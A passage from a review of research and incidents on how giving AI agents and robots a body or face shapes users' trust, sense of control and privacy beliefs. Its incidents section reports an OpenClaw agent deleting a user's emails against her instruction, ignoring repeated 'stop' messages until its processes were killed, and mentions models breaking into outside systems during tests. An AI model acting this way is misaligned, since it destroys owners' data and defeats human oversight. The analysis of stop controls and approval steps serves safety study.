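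The celebrity's face didn't improve the agent, so anyone who believed it made the agent more capable was mistaken. This makes the study better evidence of unwarranted trust than most comparisons between a robot and a speaker, which may really differ in capability. Users' milder reaction to the agent's mistakes is more worrying than their higher ratings, because mistakes are how users normally learn that they have trusted a system too much.

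However, the experiments compared one face with another, so they don't show that people would trust the same agent less if it had no face. A celebrity's face also may not have changed people's beliefs about where the agent was or whether it would stop when told.

An agent may not need to resemble someone famous to gain people's trust. Purdue Polytechnic's *Polytechnic researchers find 'familiar' AI-powered virtual agents trusted more* reports on an experiment in which an agent looked and sounded like someone the participant knew. People trusted it more and thought it more knowledgeable than an unfamiliar agent that gave the same information. A company could presumably exploit this with a voice sample and a few photographs of a customer's friend.

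*What makes a virtual celebrity agent trustworthy in VR* describes an experiment in which 30 people met several versions of Sheldon Cooper, a television comedy character, that differed in visual style and in whether the voice was cloned or synthetic. Visual style affected trust, but the type of voice did not.

*When Digital Human Avatars Emote, Users Pull Back* reports three experiments on health and tourism apps in which people trusted avatars less, and had less intention of using the app, when the avatars expressed emotions. McDonnell and Mutlu describe a study about surviving a crash landing in which people accepted more suggestions from a cartoonlike agent than from a photorealistic one, perhaps because the realistic one was less attractive. This result may be relevant to the plush characters and pillowy clouds of 2026, which don't need to look human to be persuasive.

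An avatar can also make people trust good advice too little. In an experiment by Pan and Steed, summarised by McDonnell and Mutlu, people could get advice from an avatar, a humanoid robot or a real person. They were less likely to choose the avatar's advice even when the avatar was the expert, but they reliably recognised the expert when it was the robot or the person.

### Random advice about whom to kill

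Holbrook and colleagues present the most serious challenge to the idea that physical robots are more persuasive. Their participants flew simulated drone missions and decided whether to fire a missile at each of 12 destinations. The researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage done by a drone strike, and asked them to take the task seriously.

At each destination, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each. A symbol on each photograph marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. After the participant answered, a robot gave its own opinion, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire.

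The robot couldn't see the pictures. It agreed with participants half the time, whether or not they were right. It told participants that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs.

The first experiment used a life-size humanoid robot with a moving face. Of the 135 students in the analysis, 66 had the robot in the room and 69 saw an animated version of the same height projected on a screen. The robot and the animation behaved the same way.

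People changed their identification in 58.3% of cases when the robot disagreed, but almost never when it agreed. After the robot disagreed, their decisions about whether to fire went against their original identification 61.9% of the time. People were right 72.1% of the time before hearing from the robot, but only 53.8% of the time after it disagreed with them, which is little better than chance.

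People kept correct answers more often than wrong ones. If they had changed 58.3% of their answers regardless of whether they were correct, accuracy would have dropped to about 46%. They were also more likely to change answers they had been unsure about at first.

Having the robot in the room made no detectable difference to any of this. People rated the physical robot slightly more intelligent than the projected one (4.09 versus 3.86 on a five-point scale) and slightly more alive, but they were no more likely to follow its advice.

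The null result is imprecise, however. The researchers estimated that the robot's physical presence made almost no difference to how much its disagreement swayed people, but the 95% confidence interval is wide. Presence could have reduced the disagreement's effect on the odds to about a quarter or more than tripled it. So the experiment gives no reason to think presence mattered, but it can't exclude a fairly large influence in either direction.

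Holbrook and colleagues thought both versions of the robot might have been so humanlike that physical presence added nothing. They therefore ran a second experiment online with 423 people, who each saw one of three on-screen robots. The first was the same animated humanoid. The second was a machine that had cameras but no face, and it spoke in the same way. The third looked like the second, but after explaining the task it stopped talking and gave its opinions in a text box.

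| On-screen robot | Identifications changed after it disagreed |
|---|---|
| Humanoid that talked | 67.9% |
| Machine that talked | 68.9% |
| Machine that used a text box | 65.1% |

The two talking robots influenced people slightly more than the silent one, and the differences were statistically significant. But the humanoid was no more influential than the other talking robot, so the small advantage seems to come from conversation rather than a humanlike body. People gave way even to a text box nearly two-thirds of the time.

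Participants overtrusted the robot in the sense that they followed worthless advice that made their answers worse. But they could reasonably have expected the robot to do better than they had, because they had no way to check their results, felt only about 55% confident in their own answers, and had heard that it could process such images.

The experiment also shows why trust and control need separate measurements. The robot could only talk, so participants had complete control over whether to fire the missile, but they still followed its random advice most of the time. Asking them how much control they felt would not have revealed this problem, because they could truthfully have said that every decision was their own.

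### Why the results differ

The studies that compared bodies directly differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say why some found an effect.

| Study | People | What differed | Did each person see both? | Effect on trust or compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and Murray | 71 | Pepper or Alexa | Yes | More trust in Pepper |
| Robb and colleagues | 31 | Robot head or speaker | Yes | None on the questionnaire; more chose the robot when asked to compare |
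| Haring and colleagues, first study | 60 | Coach in the room or on video | No | Longer obedience in the room, of borderline significance |
| Haresamudram and colleagues | 785 | Video of a robot or of a speaker | No | None |
| Holbrook and colleagues, first experiment | 135 | Robot in the room or projected | No | None detected |

Seeing both versions seems to affect people's responses, as it may have in the 2018 study of a walking assistant by Kim and colleagues. The two studies in which each person met both systems found the clearest preferences for a robot. The effect was most obvious in the study by Robb and colleagues, where people gave both assistants equal scores but preferred the robot when asked to choose. Mascot owners rarely have anything to compare their mascot with, so the studies that showed each person only one version are probably a better guide to their reactions.

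The experiments also differ in how much changed along with the body. Pepper and Alexa differ in almost everything, whereas the robots and speakers in the studies that found no effect shared their voices and scripts. Much of a robot's appeal may come from the way it talks. This would fit the second drone experiment, in which a talking machine without a face was as persuasive as a humanoid.

The most important difference between these experiments may be the type of decision. Bainbridge and colleagues had a robot ask for a favour, and Haring and colleagues had a coach urge people to continue. In both cases, refusing meant saying no to someone, which is probably harder face to face. In the drone experiments, participants had to decide whether they or the robot remembered a picture better. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people trust an agent when its features suit the task, and a face has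 little to do with classifying images. They expect humanlike robots to have more influence in social tasks, such as negotiating or judging someone's intentions.

If they are right, a mascot might make it harder for a user to refuse an agent's request for access to another account, but have little effect on whether the user believes the agent's figures in a spreadsheet. None of these experiments tested such a request. Testing one would be useful because each time the user agrees, the agent gains access to more while its body stays the same.

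People's opinions of the robot's competence predicted their reliance on it better than its body did. In both drone experiments, people who thought the robot was more intelligent were more likely to change their answers when it disagreed. A body could still increase reliance by making a system seem more intelligent, and the small difference in intelligence ratings is weak evidence for this. But an agent without a body can give the same impression by writing confident, fluent text.

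## What users say in interviews and surveys

Few of the experiments asked people where they thought a system was or how far it reached. Interviewers have come closer to asking, mostly in studies of voice assistants on phones and smart speakers. A phone assistant like Siri has no face, and a smart speaker's body is little more than a casing, so these interviews show what people think about a remote system before a designer gives it a character.

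### Who is speaking

In a 2019 study of source orientation, Andrea Guzman interviewed people about phone assistants such as Siri. Some heard a voice *in* the phone, an assistant distinct from the device. Others heard the voice *of* the phone itself, or of something behind it. Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar (2019), in *"Phantom Friend" or "Just a Box with Information"*, describe the split more simply, as between people who perceived an "entity" and people who perceived a "device".

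The interviews come from a project for which Guzman approached 64 participants in libraries, transit stations and other public places in a large Midwestern US city. Their answers varied more than one would expect if everyone thought the nearest machine was speaking. But people may act as though the phone is talking even if they describe it differently to an interviewer.

None of these answers is clearly a mistake about where the system runs. A person who thinks of Siri as a character in the phone may still know that Apple's servers do much of the processing.

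*Ontological Boundaries Between Humans and Computers and the Implications for Human-Machine Communication* (Guzman, 2020) analysed what 73 people said about how humans differ from computers. The phone assistant project supplied 46 of them, and a similar project on software that writes news supplied the other 27. They said that humans and computers differ in autonomy, and that computers are tools while humans use them. A system seen as a tool may seem controllable, because a tool has no plans of its own. Calling phone assistants tools was fair in 2015, when Guzman first wrote about the project, but someone who thinks of today's agents in the same way may expect more obedience than they will get.

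### Where the words go

To find out whether people are wrong about a system's location, an interviewer has to ask about something checkable, such as where it processes speech. *PowerCut and Obfuscator* (2018) reports that a minority of its interviewees didn't know that smart speakers send commands elsewhere for processing. So some people have a false belief about location even when the device has no face, though most of this small group did not.

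Several people who knew about the servers were comfortable with being recorded because they thought the company would learn nothing new from one more voice among so many users. Yet all of them agreed that recording and storing data was unacceptable.

Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, studied five older adults who were getting used to smart speakers with screens. They prepared cards about information flows, adapted to each person's earlier interviews and usage logs. The participants expressed little worry at first, but the cards brought out more specific concerns. Participants didn't know who could access their data, and they found it hard to tell the speaker's own functions from other companies' apps. Cuadra and colleagues conclude that the participants didn't understand the system well enough to give proper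 consent.

Not knowing who has access is different from believing that nobody does, so this isn't quite a false belief that the system is bounded. But it leaves people unaware of how widely their words can be shared. By default, Amazon saves what people say to Alexa in the cloud, where anyone with the account password, such as a grandchild or whoever set up the device, can get at it. A sample of five is too small to show how common such gaps are, and participants had no bodiless version of the assistant for comparison. The confusion about apps may have come from the assistant's voice rather than the physical device, since apps from thousands of outside developers can all use the same voice.

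People also choose where to put a smart speaker to protect their privacy. In *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (2025), owners in Saudi Arabia said that privacy and control influenced where they put the device. One kept it in a bedroom "because of the privacy". This protects the owner's privacy from relatives and guests, and the microphone can't pick up a conversation at the other end of the house. But it doesn't affect what the company does with the speech the microphone does pick up, so whether the owner is mistaken depends on whom they want privacy from.

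### A friend when it answers

Pradhan and colleagues put Amazon Echo Dots in the homes of seven people aged 65 to 83 for three weeks. None had used a voice assistant before, and six lived alone. The researchers interviewed each person four times, collected daily diary entries through automated phone calls, and checked the speakers' logs.

Every participant described Alexa in human terms at some point. Three called it a friend, including one who called it a "phantom friend". But the same people also called it an object or a program, sometimes at almost the same moment.

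Whether people saw Alexa as a person or an object depended mainly on whether it responded to them. One woman said it was just an object while it sat there, but she could think of it as a person when it answered her. Another loved hearing it use her name. When it didn't respond to what people had said, or seemed to say the same thing to everyone, they saw it as a machine again.

Loneliness mattered too. One woman liked having Alexa say goodnight, even though her neighbours had already done so in the lobby. Another missed her family and imagined one of their faces to go with the voice, giving Alexa an avatar that the product lacked. Over the three weeks, two people who had begun by treating Alexa as company came to see it as a program or an object, while two who had felt odd or silly talking to it warmed to it.

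One woman's sense of the speaker also depended on which room she was in. When she was in the same room as the speaker, she felt that someone was with her, but from the kitchen next door she treated it more like a phone. She didn't talk to it while cooking, although it could have heard her. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that she may have had no sign that it was listening. If she also assumed that it couldn't overhear her there, she was underestimating its range, but she never said that she assumed this. She explained that she was used to drying her hands before picking up a phone.

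People who used human language for the device could still understand it accurately. The woman with the phantom friend sometimes said "she" because saying "Alexa" would have activated the speaker, so she knew that it listened even when nobody was using it. Researchers who count pronouns would have recorded this as anthropomorphism. The woman who avoided using Alexa from the kitchen came to suspect that its chat feature was mainly there to record her, because it conversed so poorly. This suggests that a more fluent assistant might have made her less wary.

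These interviews support only part of Epley and colleagues' theory. Knowledge of humans and the desire for company both seemed to make people see the speaker as a person. Pradhan and colleagues found no clear evidence that the wish to explain and predict its behavior had the same effect, and this is the part of the theory most relevant to perceived control.

### Companions with imagined bodies

In *If I Can See You*, Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026) asked 17 people who had close relationships with AI companions to imagine them with bodies. Twelve described the companion as a close friend and five as a romantic partner. For three weeks, participants kept diaries, often with photographs, of places where the companion might appear to them through augmented-reality glasses. The researchers edited companions into the photographs and used the pictures in interviews, but no participant tried a working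 version.

Several people expected a body to make the companion easier to locate and understand. One said that putting a face to an abstract voice "actually gives you confidence". Designers have long seen this as an advantage. *It Brought the Model to Life* (Reinders, Butler and Marriott, 2025) cites Justine Cassell's point that a body lets users locate the intelligence in an otherwise "invisible computer". The talking models of the pyramids and a rocket in that study, made for blind people and people with low vision, used Google's cloud services to recognise speech, so a user who thought all the intelligence was inside the model would have been wrong.

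But people also thought a body would limit the companion and fix it in one form. With only a voice, they could imagine any appearance they liked. One man expected a virtual body to make only a few movements, such as spinning or waving. Another said that too much embodiment could spoil the fantasy by making the AI seem "too weak in a limiting way".

That remark comes closer than any other in these studies to saying that a body makes a system seem bounded. In the experiments, researchers mostly had to infer this from ratings. However, the man was predicting how he would feel about a body that didn't exist, so there was no real system whose reach he could have underestimated. He was also talking about fantasy, not about whether the companion could read his messages or keep a record of what he said. His complaint about limited movements might even be correct. One woman expected almost the opposite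 effect, because three-dimensional figures reminded her of smarter AI.

The participants' comments on privacy suggest that they didn't expect a body to confine the system. One said his companion had access to a lot of private information. Another feared that what he disclosed could "affect you forever", for example through blackmail. Yet several expected to confide more in a companion they could see. If they are right, a body could make people less careful without changing what they believe about where their data goes.

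Participants disagreed about control. One woman thought a machine-like companion would be "more controllable" than a more independent one, and said a figure that walked around freely might feel as if it was overpowering her. She wanted to hear its footsteps. A man said a humanlike companion would be "not someone you can control", but he meant this as praise, because the conversation would feel more equal. These comments fit the theory that a body can seem to have a will of its own.

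Three people wanted to see the figure or at least know where it was. That would keep it from startling them, but it wouldn't help them supervise the software, which could be sending an email while the figure sat on the sofa. One man said he would trust an embodied companion more because it "feels more present and transparent". This is probably the closest any participant came to false confidence about control, since seeing a figure doesn't show what the system is doing.

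### Surveys of comfort and credibility

Surveys reach more people than interviews, but they tend to ask how users feel about an assistant, not where they think it is. *Sounds Good and Feels Better*, a University of Kansas study published in *Information & Management*, surveyed 277 people who used AI voice assistants. The researchers used structural equation modelling, which tests whether the correlations between people's answers fit an assumed chain of causes. KU News reported the study in October 2026 in *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*.

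People who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Humanlike qualities lowered perceived risk only through enjoyment, and the effect strengthened as people felt more comfortable. Andrew Chen, one of the researchers, explains that users can't easily judge what is behind the system, so they go by how it makes them feel and "kind of forget about" the rest. If he is right, people can become overconfident without believing that the assistant is confined to a box.

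The Kansas survey measured only how risky people thought their assistants were, so it can't show whether those who enjoyed their assistant underestimated the danger or the others exaggerated it. Feeling safe could also have led people to enjoy their assistant, rather than the reverse, because an assistant is easier to enjoy if it doesn't worry you. People who found assistants too risky had presumably stopped using them, which would have kept them out of the survey.

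AIhub's *Navigating the new era of commerce* (2024) describes an earlier study, with similar strengths and weaknesses, in which people listened to clips of Alexa, Google Home and Siri. A humanlike voice was associated with more social presence, social presence with seeming friendlier, and friendliness with listeners feeling safer.

In *Tool or Social Actor?*, Klein and Utz (2026) surveyed the same users of conversational AI over four rounds, which makes it possible to check whether such links hold as a person's views change. The survey started with 618 people and ended with 485. Within each round, whether people saw the AI as a tool or a social actor was linked to how credible they found it, through how much they enjoyed it and how intelligent it seemed. There was no such link for whether they mainly typed or talked to it.

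They then separated lasting differences between people from changes within each person, and the results didn't support the same chain over time. So the links within each round may mostly reflect differences between people, with enthusiasts rating everything highly. Credibility isn't the same as security risk, but the same explanation could apply to the Kansas study, where enjoyment is also the middle link.

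Another analysis from the same project, Luther and Sarigül's *From Tools to Companions?*, followed people through six rounds in a year, with 1,007 participants in total. Users increasingly saw AI as a tool, although Luther and Sarigül had expected them to see it increasingly as a social actor. This may ease worries about people mistaking software for a friend, but it is less reassuring about control, because people normally expect a tool to stay where they put it and do nothing until they pick it up.

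### Agreement and conflict with the laboratory

Researchers can find false beliefs through interviews, but they need a comparison group to show that a body caused them. Users' answers also depend on how researchers ask. The older adults in the study by Cuadra and colleagues voiced few concerns until they saw the cards. In the 2018 study of a walking assistant, participants doubted their privacy with the voice-only version when asked in a questionnaire whether it could still hear them.

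People's stated beliefs can also differ from their reactions. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people's beliefs didn't change when a virtual character's controller did. But the switch seemed to affect how much they liked the character and how strongly they felt its social presence, which depended more on how long a human had been in control. A survey that measured only social presence would have missed that people's beliefs hadn't changed.

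Surveys and experiments conflict most clearly over perceived control. *Assessing How the "Humanness" of Smart Voice Assistants (SVAs) Drives Consumer Satisfaction* (2025) surveyed 449 people and found that those who saw their assistant as more humanlike and more autonomous felt more in control. In the balloon game, people felt less in control when a robot could act before them. The two results may be compatible, because the robot was a rival with its own score, while a voice assistant normally acts for its user. An autonomous assistant might therefore seem to need less help. Satisfied customers may also rate everything highly, including control.

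Interviews with people who used assistive robots support the idea that feeling in control depends partly on things going as expected. *Control Without Control* (2026) reports that users could feel in control without giving explicit commands, even with only a rough idea of how a robot responded to their natural behaviour. They felt less in control when it made mistakes, such as offering a bite of food too early. Similarly, men sharing a virtual body felt some control over its hand when it went where they expected, even when they had none. People being fed notice a mistake immediately, but someone whose agent is working on a distant server may not find out for days.

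The evidence on privacy is mixed too. Biswas and Murray found that people worried less about privacy with the robot Pepper than with Alexa. *Social Robotics for Disabled Students* (2026) compared a robot, an agent without a body and an ordinary laptop in two roles. When the system acted as a sounding board, people rated the robot as somewhat more private than the bodiless agent, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.091). When it directed students to sources of help, they rated the laptop as more private than the bodiless agent (p = 0.047), and the robot didn't differ significantly from the laptop. Perhaps people are uneasy about a voice with no visible source, and any familiar device would reassure them about as well as a robot.

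## Incidents in which the visible body and the working system came apart

When a product goes wrong in public, reporters or the owner often find out where the system was running, what it could reach, and which way of stopping it worked. Most laboratory studies don't establish these facts. Incidents can therefore show how much control an owner had. They are weaker evidence about beliefs, and only occasionally show why the owner expected more control, because owners rarely record their expectations beforehand, nobody can rerun the event without the body, and uneventful cases don't make the news.

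### An inbox and a Mac mini

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people set up themselves. Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data* explains that it runs on the owner's hardware or a rented cloud machine. It takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, forwards them to a large language model such as Claude, and can then open files, run commands and use a browser.

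In February 2026, Summer Yue was running the AI agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home. Yue directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, and 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent* describes her as supposedly the person there who makes sure that powerful AI tools don't act against human interests. The agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks, so she gave it her real one. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026).

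A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context. When a long job fills the context, the agent compresses the earlier text, which Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* calls context compaction. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger this. By her account, the compressed version left out her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails.

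Her screenshots show that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm, told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands throughout, including one it labelled a "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than February 15 except messages on a keep list. Yue ran to the Mac mini and, as she later told the agent, "killed all the processes on the host", meaning that she shut down the programs running on that computer. Accounts differ on how much mail the agent deleted. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-written entry in an incident database, reports hundreds of emails, while IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports thousands.

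### What the box could stop

The chat on Yue's phone accurately showed her what the agent was doing, listing its commands as it ran them. But the agent program ran on the Mac mini, the model probably ran on another company's servers, and the emails were in an account with a mail provider, so none of the work happened on the phone.

One could read the case as a point in favour of bodies. The program was running on the Mac mini, and shutting it down there ended the job, so anyone who thought of the Mac mini as the agent's location would have run to the right place. If Yue had been using an agent in a data centre, such as Muse or a dot, she would have had no machine in the house to run to and would have depended on the provider's pause button. Ending a process also needs no cooperation from the agent, whereas a message that says "stop" has an effect only if the agent reads it and complies.

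The other reading starts from where the damage was. The Mac mini was unharmed, but the agent deleted mail from an account that Yue could have opened from any computer, so the machine's physical boundaries did not limit the damage. Shutting the program down couldn't undo the deletions it had already made, and she could do it only because she was at home. On a train, she would have needed another way to stop the agent, perhaps by withdrawing its access to her mail. That would have protected the inbox wherever the program was running, though it isn't clear that she could have done it quickly from a phone.

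The two readings are compatible because they concern different beliefs. The belief that the agent program was located in the box was true, but the belief that the box confined it was false. Whether the program could be controlled depended on how far away its owner was.

Neither reading shows that the box made Yue overconfident, and she gave a different explanation. When a software developer asked whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails or had made a rookie mistake, she said it was a rookie mistake. She wrote that she had become overconfident because the workflow "had been working on my toy inbox for weeks". This is ordinary overtrust based on a good record, and the trial hadn't tested the effect of inbox size, which turned out to matter. Her explanation was a quick reply on social media, and people can be wrong about what reassured them. Still, a Mac mini is a plain metal box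 with no face, and nothing she wrote suggests that it made her feel safe. People can also put too much confidence in containment when there is no avatar. Anthropic's September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes how its models broke into real outside systems during supposedly sealed-off tests, which a misconfiguration had connected to the internet.

The agent's behavior was most humanlike afterward, when it admitted violating Yue's instruction, told her she was right to be upset and, IBTimes UK reports, promised that it wouldn't happen again. That would be some reason to give a human assistant another chance, but this agent had lost the instruction when it compacted long text. Yue can rely on its promise only if the rule is now stored where compaction can't remove it.

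### Why people buy a computer for their agent

Yue's set-up was fashionable. Forrester describes social media photographs of neat stacks of Mac minis, with captions such as "I bought this so my AI butler has somewhere to live". The practical reason for using a small computer that is always on is that an agent on a laptop stops when the laptop goes to sleep. For example, Willison quotes a warning in the documentation for Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop app, that scheduled tasks run only while the computer is awake and the app is open.

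The caption is mostly a joke. Its author had to connect the agent to a model and various accounts, so presumably knows that it isn't confined to the box. But a separate machine can also look like a safety measure, and it does protect against some risks.

| Risk | What a separate machine does about it | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads or damages files on the owner's everyday computer | Removes most of the risk, if the two computers share no files or passwords | Care over what the owner copies across |
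| The owner can't stop the program | Helps an owner who is nearby and knows what to shut down | A remote stop that doesn't rely on the agent to obey |
| The agent deletes or sends mail from the owner's account | Nothing | A separate account with few permissions |
| The agent loses an instruction to ask first | Nothing | An approval step that other software enforces |
| A stranger hides instructions to the agent in an email or on a web page | Protects only what is on the everyday computer | Few permissions, and approval steps |
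| The company that runs the model receives private text | Nothing, if the model is on that company's servers | A model that runs on the owner's machine |

Forrester's advice to companies covers much of the right-hand column. It recommends separate bot accounts with restricted permissions, and technical controls that require a person's confirmation before an agent deletes data or sends email outside the company. Such a control would probably have saved Yue's inbox. Her rule about waiting for approval existed only as text in the model's context, whereas a check in other software would have survived the compaction.

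Forrester also recommends isolating the agent on "dedicated devices or virtual machines". A virtual machine has no body, but it separates the agent from the owner's files in much the same way as a dedicated device. So the protection comes from the separation, which doesn't require a visible device. Buying one might even do harm if it makes people feel that they have dealt with safety, and they then give the agent the password to their main email account. That is a guess, and Yue's case doesn't support it.

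A physical machine does give supervisors one advantage, because they may notice when someone asks to buy it. Forrester suggests, half in jest, that security staff treat a wave of requests for Mac minis as a hint that employees are running personal agents.

### Vacuum cleaners that strangers could look through

Switching off the machine itself also worked for Daniel Swenson, a Minnesota lawyer whose robot vacuum, an Ecovacs Deebot X2, came under a stranger's control in 2024. The vacuum began making sounds like a broken-up radio signal. According to Gizmodo, Swenson saw in its app that someone was using its live camera feed and remote control, but he thought this might be an error. He reset the password and rebooted the robot. Almost immediately it started moving again, and a voice from its speaker shouted racist obscenities at the family. PC Gamer's *Robot vacuum cleaners are being hacked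 to spy on your family* reports that it went quiet only when Swenson switched it off. He then put it in the garage.

As with the Mac mini, the controls that went through software failed and the one on the machine worked. The power switch was the right control because the intruder needed the vacuum's camera, speaker and wheels. Unlike Yue's agent, the vacuum had no email account that it could use to do damage elsewhere.

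Swenson mistook an intruder's actions for a glitch. He may have found it hard to believe that someone outside the house was controlling a machine in front of him, which would fit the idea that a body makes a system seem self-contained. But people also dismiss strange messages from banking apps, so the robot's body may not have been the reason.

The voice at least warned the family. Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024) points out that the intruders could have watched silently. Journalists showed that this was possible. Fell's *Robot vacuum hacked .. photos, camera, audio* (2024) describes how a team silently photographed a consenting owner through an Ecovacs robot without entering the building. Fell also reports that one buyer, Sean Kelly, chose the company's flagship model because he thought it would have the best security money could buy, so his false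 confidence came from the price.

A larger case followed in February 2026, with no warning to the owners. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a video game controller, so he built an app that could communicate with DJI's servers. The servers gave him owner access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*. He could have watched through their cameras and turned on their microphones. He could also work out the approximate location of the homes, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. He reported the problem instead of exploiting it.

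An owner looking at a Romo would have seen a vacuum cleaner at its dock. The owner could have unplugged it but had no reason to. The fault and the repair were both on DJI's servers. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says that the company found the problem itself in late January, that two outside researchers later reported it too, and that the company found no evidence of misuse. DJI installed fixes on February 8 and 10 without any action from owners. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reports that Azdoufal has shared an email in which DJI promised him $30,000 for one of his discoveries.

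The news site DroneXL had publicly misjudged the Romo before the breach. In October 2025, it described the vacuum as "privacy by design" because the device stored its maps of people's rooms locally and not in the cloud. After the breach, DroneXL (2026) maintained that local storage had been a real protection, but acknowledged that it did not protect the live camera feed. It may not have protected the maps much either, since Azdoufal says he could compile floor plans of the homes.

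The informed reviewer misjudged whether the system was bounded, but the vacuum's appearance had little to do with that mistake. Knowing one true fact about where the data was made the whole product seem more self-contained than it was. Owners of a desk robot could make the same mistake if they hear that it recognises faces "on the device" and conclude that no data leaves it.

### A humanoid with a person behind it

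Unlike the people in those cases, buyers of NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, agree to let a stranger operate it. NEO is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has a machine-washable knitted cover. Its maker, 1X, sells it for $20,000 or rents it out for $499 a month. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it, it loaded a dishwasher and folded a sweater, but it did none of the tasks autonomously, according to Fortune (2025). An employee in a virtual-reality headset was watching through its cameras and controlling its body.

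Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), a Russian magazine article, says that a chip inside NEO makes basic decisions without a constant connection to a data centre. For a chore the robot hasn't been trained to do, the owner books a session in an app, and an operator connects at that time and does the job with the robot's hands. 1X uses the session to train its model. Either the robot's own software or a remote operator may therefore be controlling the same arm at different times of day.

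Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that 1X tells buyers its workers may see into their homes and requires their consent. Buyers can blur people in the picture and declare rooms off limits. Operators need the owner's approval to connect, and a ring on the robot's head glows during a session. An owner who has read and accepted these terms doesn't have a false belief about who may be looking.

It is harder to say whether the controls will hold. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that 1X planned its first deliveries to private customers by the end of 2026. There is therefore little experience from homes to test the company's promises against. 1X's chief executive has acknowledged that there is always some risk of a security breach, according to The Jerusalem Post.

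Telling people about the operators seems to make them wary. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) reports a poll of the site's WhatsApp followers, who were told that a human could control NEO remotely and then asked how they felt about an AI robot learning from data in their home. Of the 870 who answered, 409 were unsure but still thought a housekeeping robot would be awesome, 340 called it awful and a total breach of privacy, and only 48 were happy to let it train at home. The respondents were volunteers who hadn't met the robot, and no group saw NEO without the explanation, so the poll can't show what people would assume from the body alone.

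People who never saw the terms, such as guests, children and a babysitter, are the most likely to make the wrong assumption. Unless someone has explained the ring to them, they see only a light. Advertising doesn't help the public much either. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers and found that five didn't state whether the robot was acting by itself.

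Greater autonomy could make this mistake more common. 1X says that a newer model lets NEO generate and carry out actions on its own across many situations. If that is right, operators will connect less often, and owners who have watched the robot work alone for months may stop thinking about who else could connect to it. Participants in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues similarly kept their first belief about who controlled a character.

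### A robot that needed its maker

Unlike Yue and Swenson, who had trouble stopping a machine, families who owned Moxie couldn't keep theirs running. Moxie was a $799 robot for children aged 5 to 10. According to AppleInsider, it had a large face that kept eye contact and a soft surface for hugging. It told jokes, played games and chatted with children about their feelings.

In December 2024, Embodied, the maker of the children's robot Moxie, announced that it was closing because an investor had pulled out. Everything Moxie did required a constant connection to an AI system in the cloud, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024), and the company expected all the robots to stop working, probably within days. It offered no refunds. Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot* says the AI came from OpenAI, so the robot depended on at least two companies.

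Embodied's *Closing FAQs* told parents that no feature would work offline and that they couldn't replace the cloud services with anything at home. This was a forecast, and the company was looking for a new owner and for ways to keep the robots running longer. Parents could do nothing to bring about either. They had full control over the robot as an object, and could carry it, switch it off or put it in a cupboard, but they couldn't make it talk.

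The closure also affected what children had told the robot. Embodied promised to delete personal data when it dissolved, but if another company bought Embodied, the data would go to the buyer and fall under the buyer's privacy policy. At the robot's launch, IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* reported that camera images would stay on the device, and that a key chosen by the parent would keep anything in the cloud anonymous even to Embodied. A parent may well have been right that the images stayed on the robot, but would have been wrong to assume that the conversations did too.

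There is only slight evidence that Moxie's face made families think the whole companion was inside it. Videos of parents breaking the news to their children spread on TikTok, but they show attachment, which a child can feel without any view about servers. Embodied's notice included answers to three separate questions about whether Moxie could work without the cloud, which suggests that the company expected many owners not to know. Yet parents could have known about the cloud and not considered that the company might fail. Players of online games, which have no body to mislead them, also fail to consider that a publisher might shut down its servers.

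## Interface designs that could make a body an honest cue

Moxie's face didn't show that the robot needed a company's servers to talk, and a docked Romo vacuum gave no sign that a stranger could look through its camera. Designers could respond by removing the body or by making it show more of what the system is doing. They were debating a version of this choice long before agents could send email for people.

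### Sliders or agents

Shneiderman and Maes (1997), in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, debated whether people should operate software themselves or hand tasks over to it. Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at what they want, see the effect almost at once and can reverse it. His FilmFinder plotted 1,500 films by year and popularity, and dragging a slider removed films that were too long. He argued that people who can see the options and the effect of each action feel in control, and can therefore take responsibility for the result.

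Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, replied that this suits trained users and well-organised data. She said the web was disorganised and constantly changing, and many of its new users couldn't program a video recorder. She argued that people delegate when they have too much to do, and said she wouldn't repair her own car even if its engine had a perfect interface. One of her lab's agents sold second-hand goods. The owner of a CD could set an asking price of $12, a minimum of $9 and a deadline of two months, and the agent would negotiate the sale.

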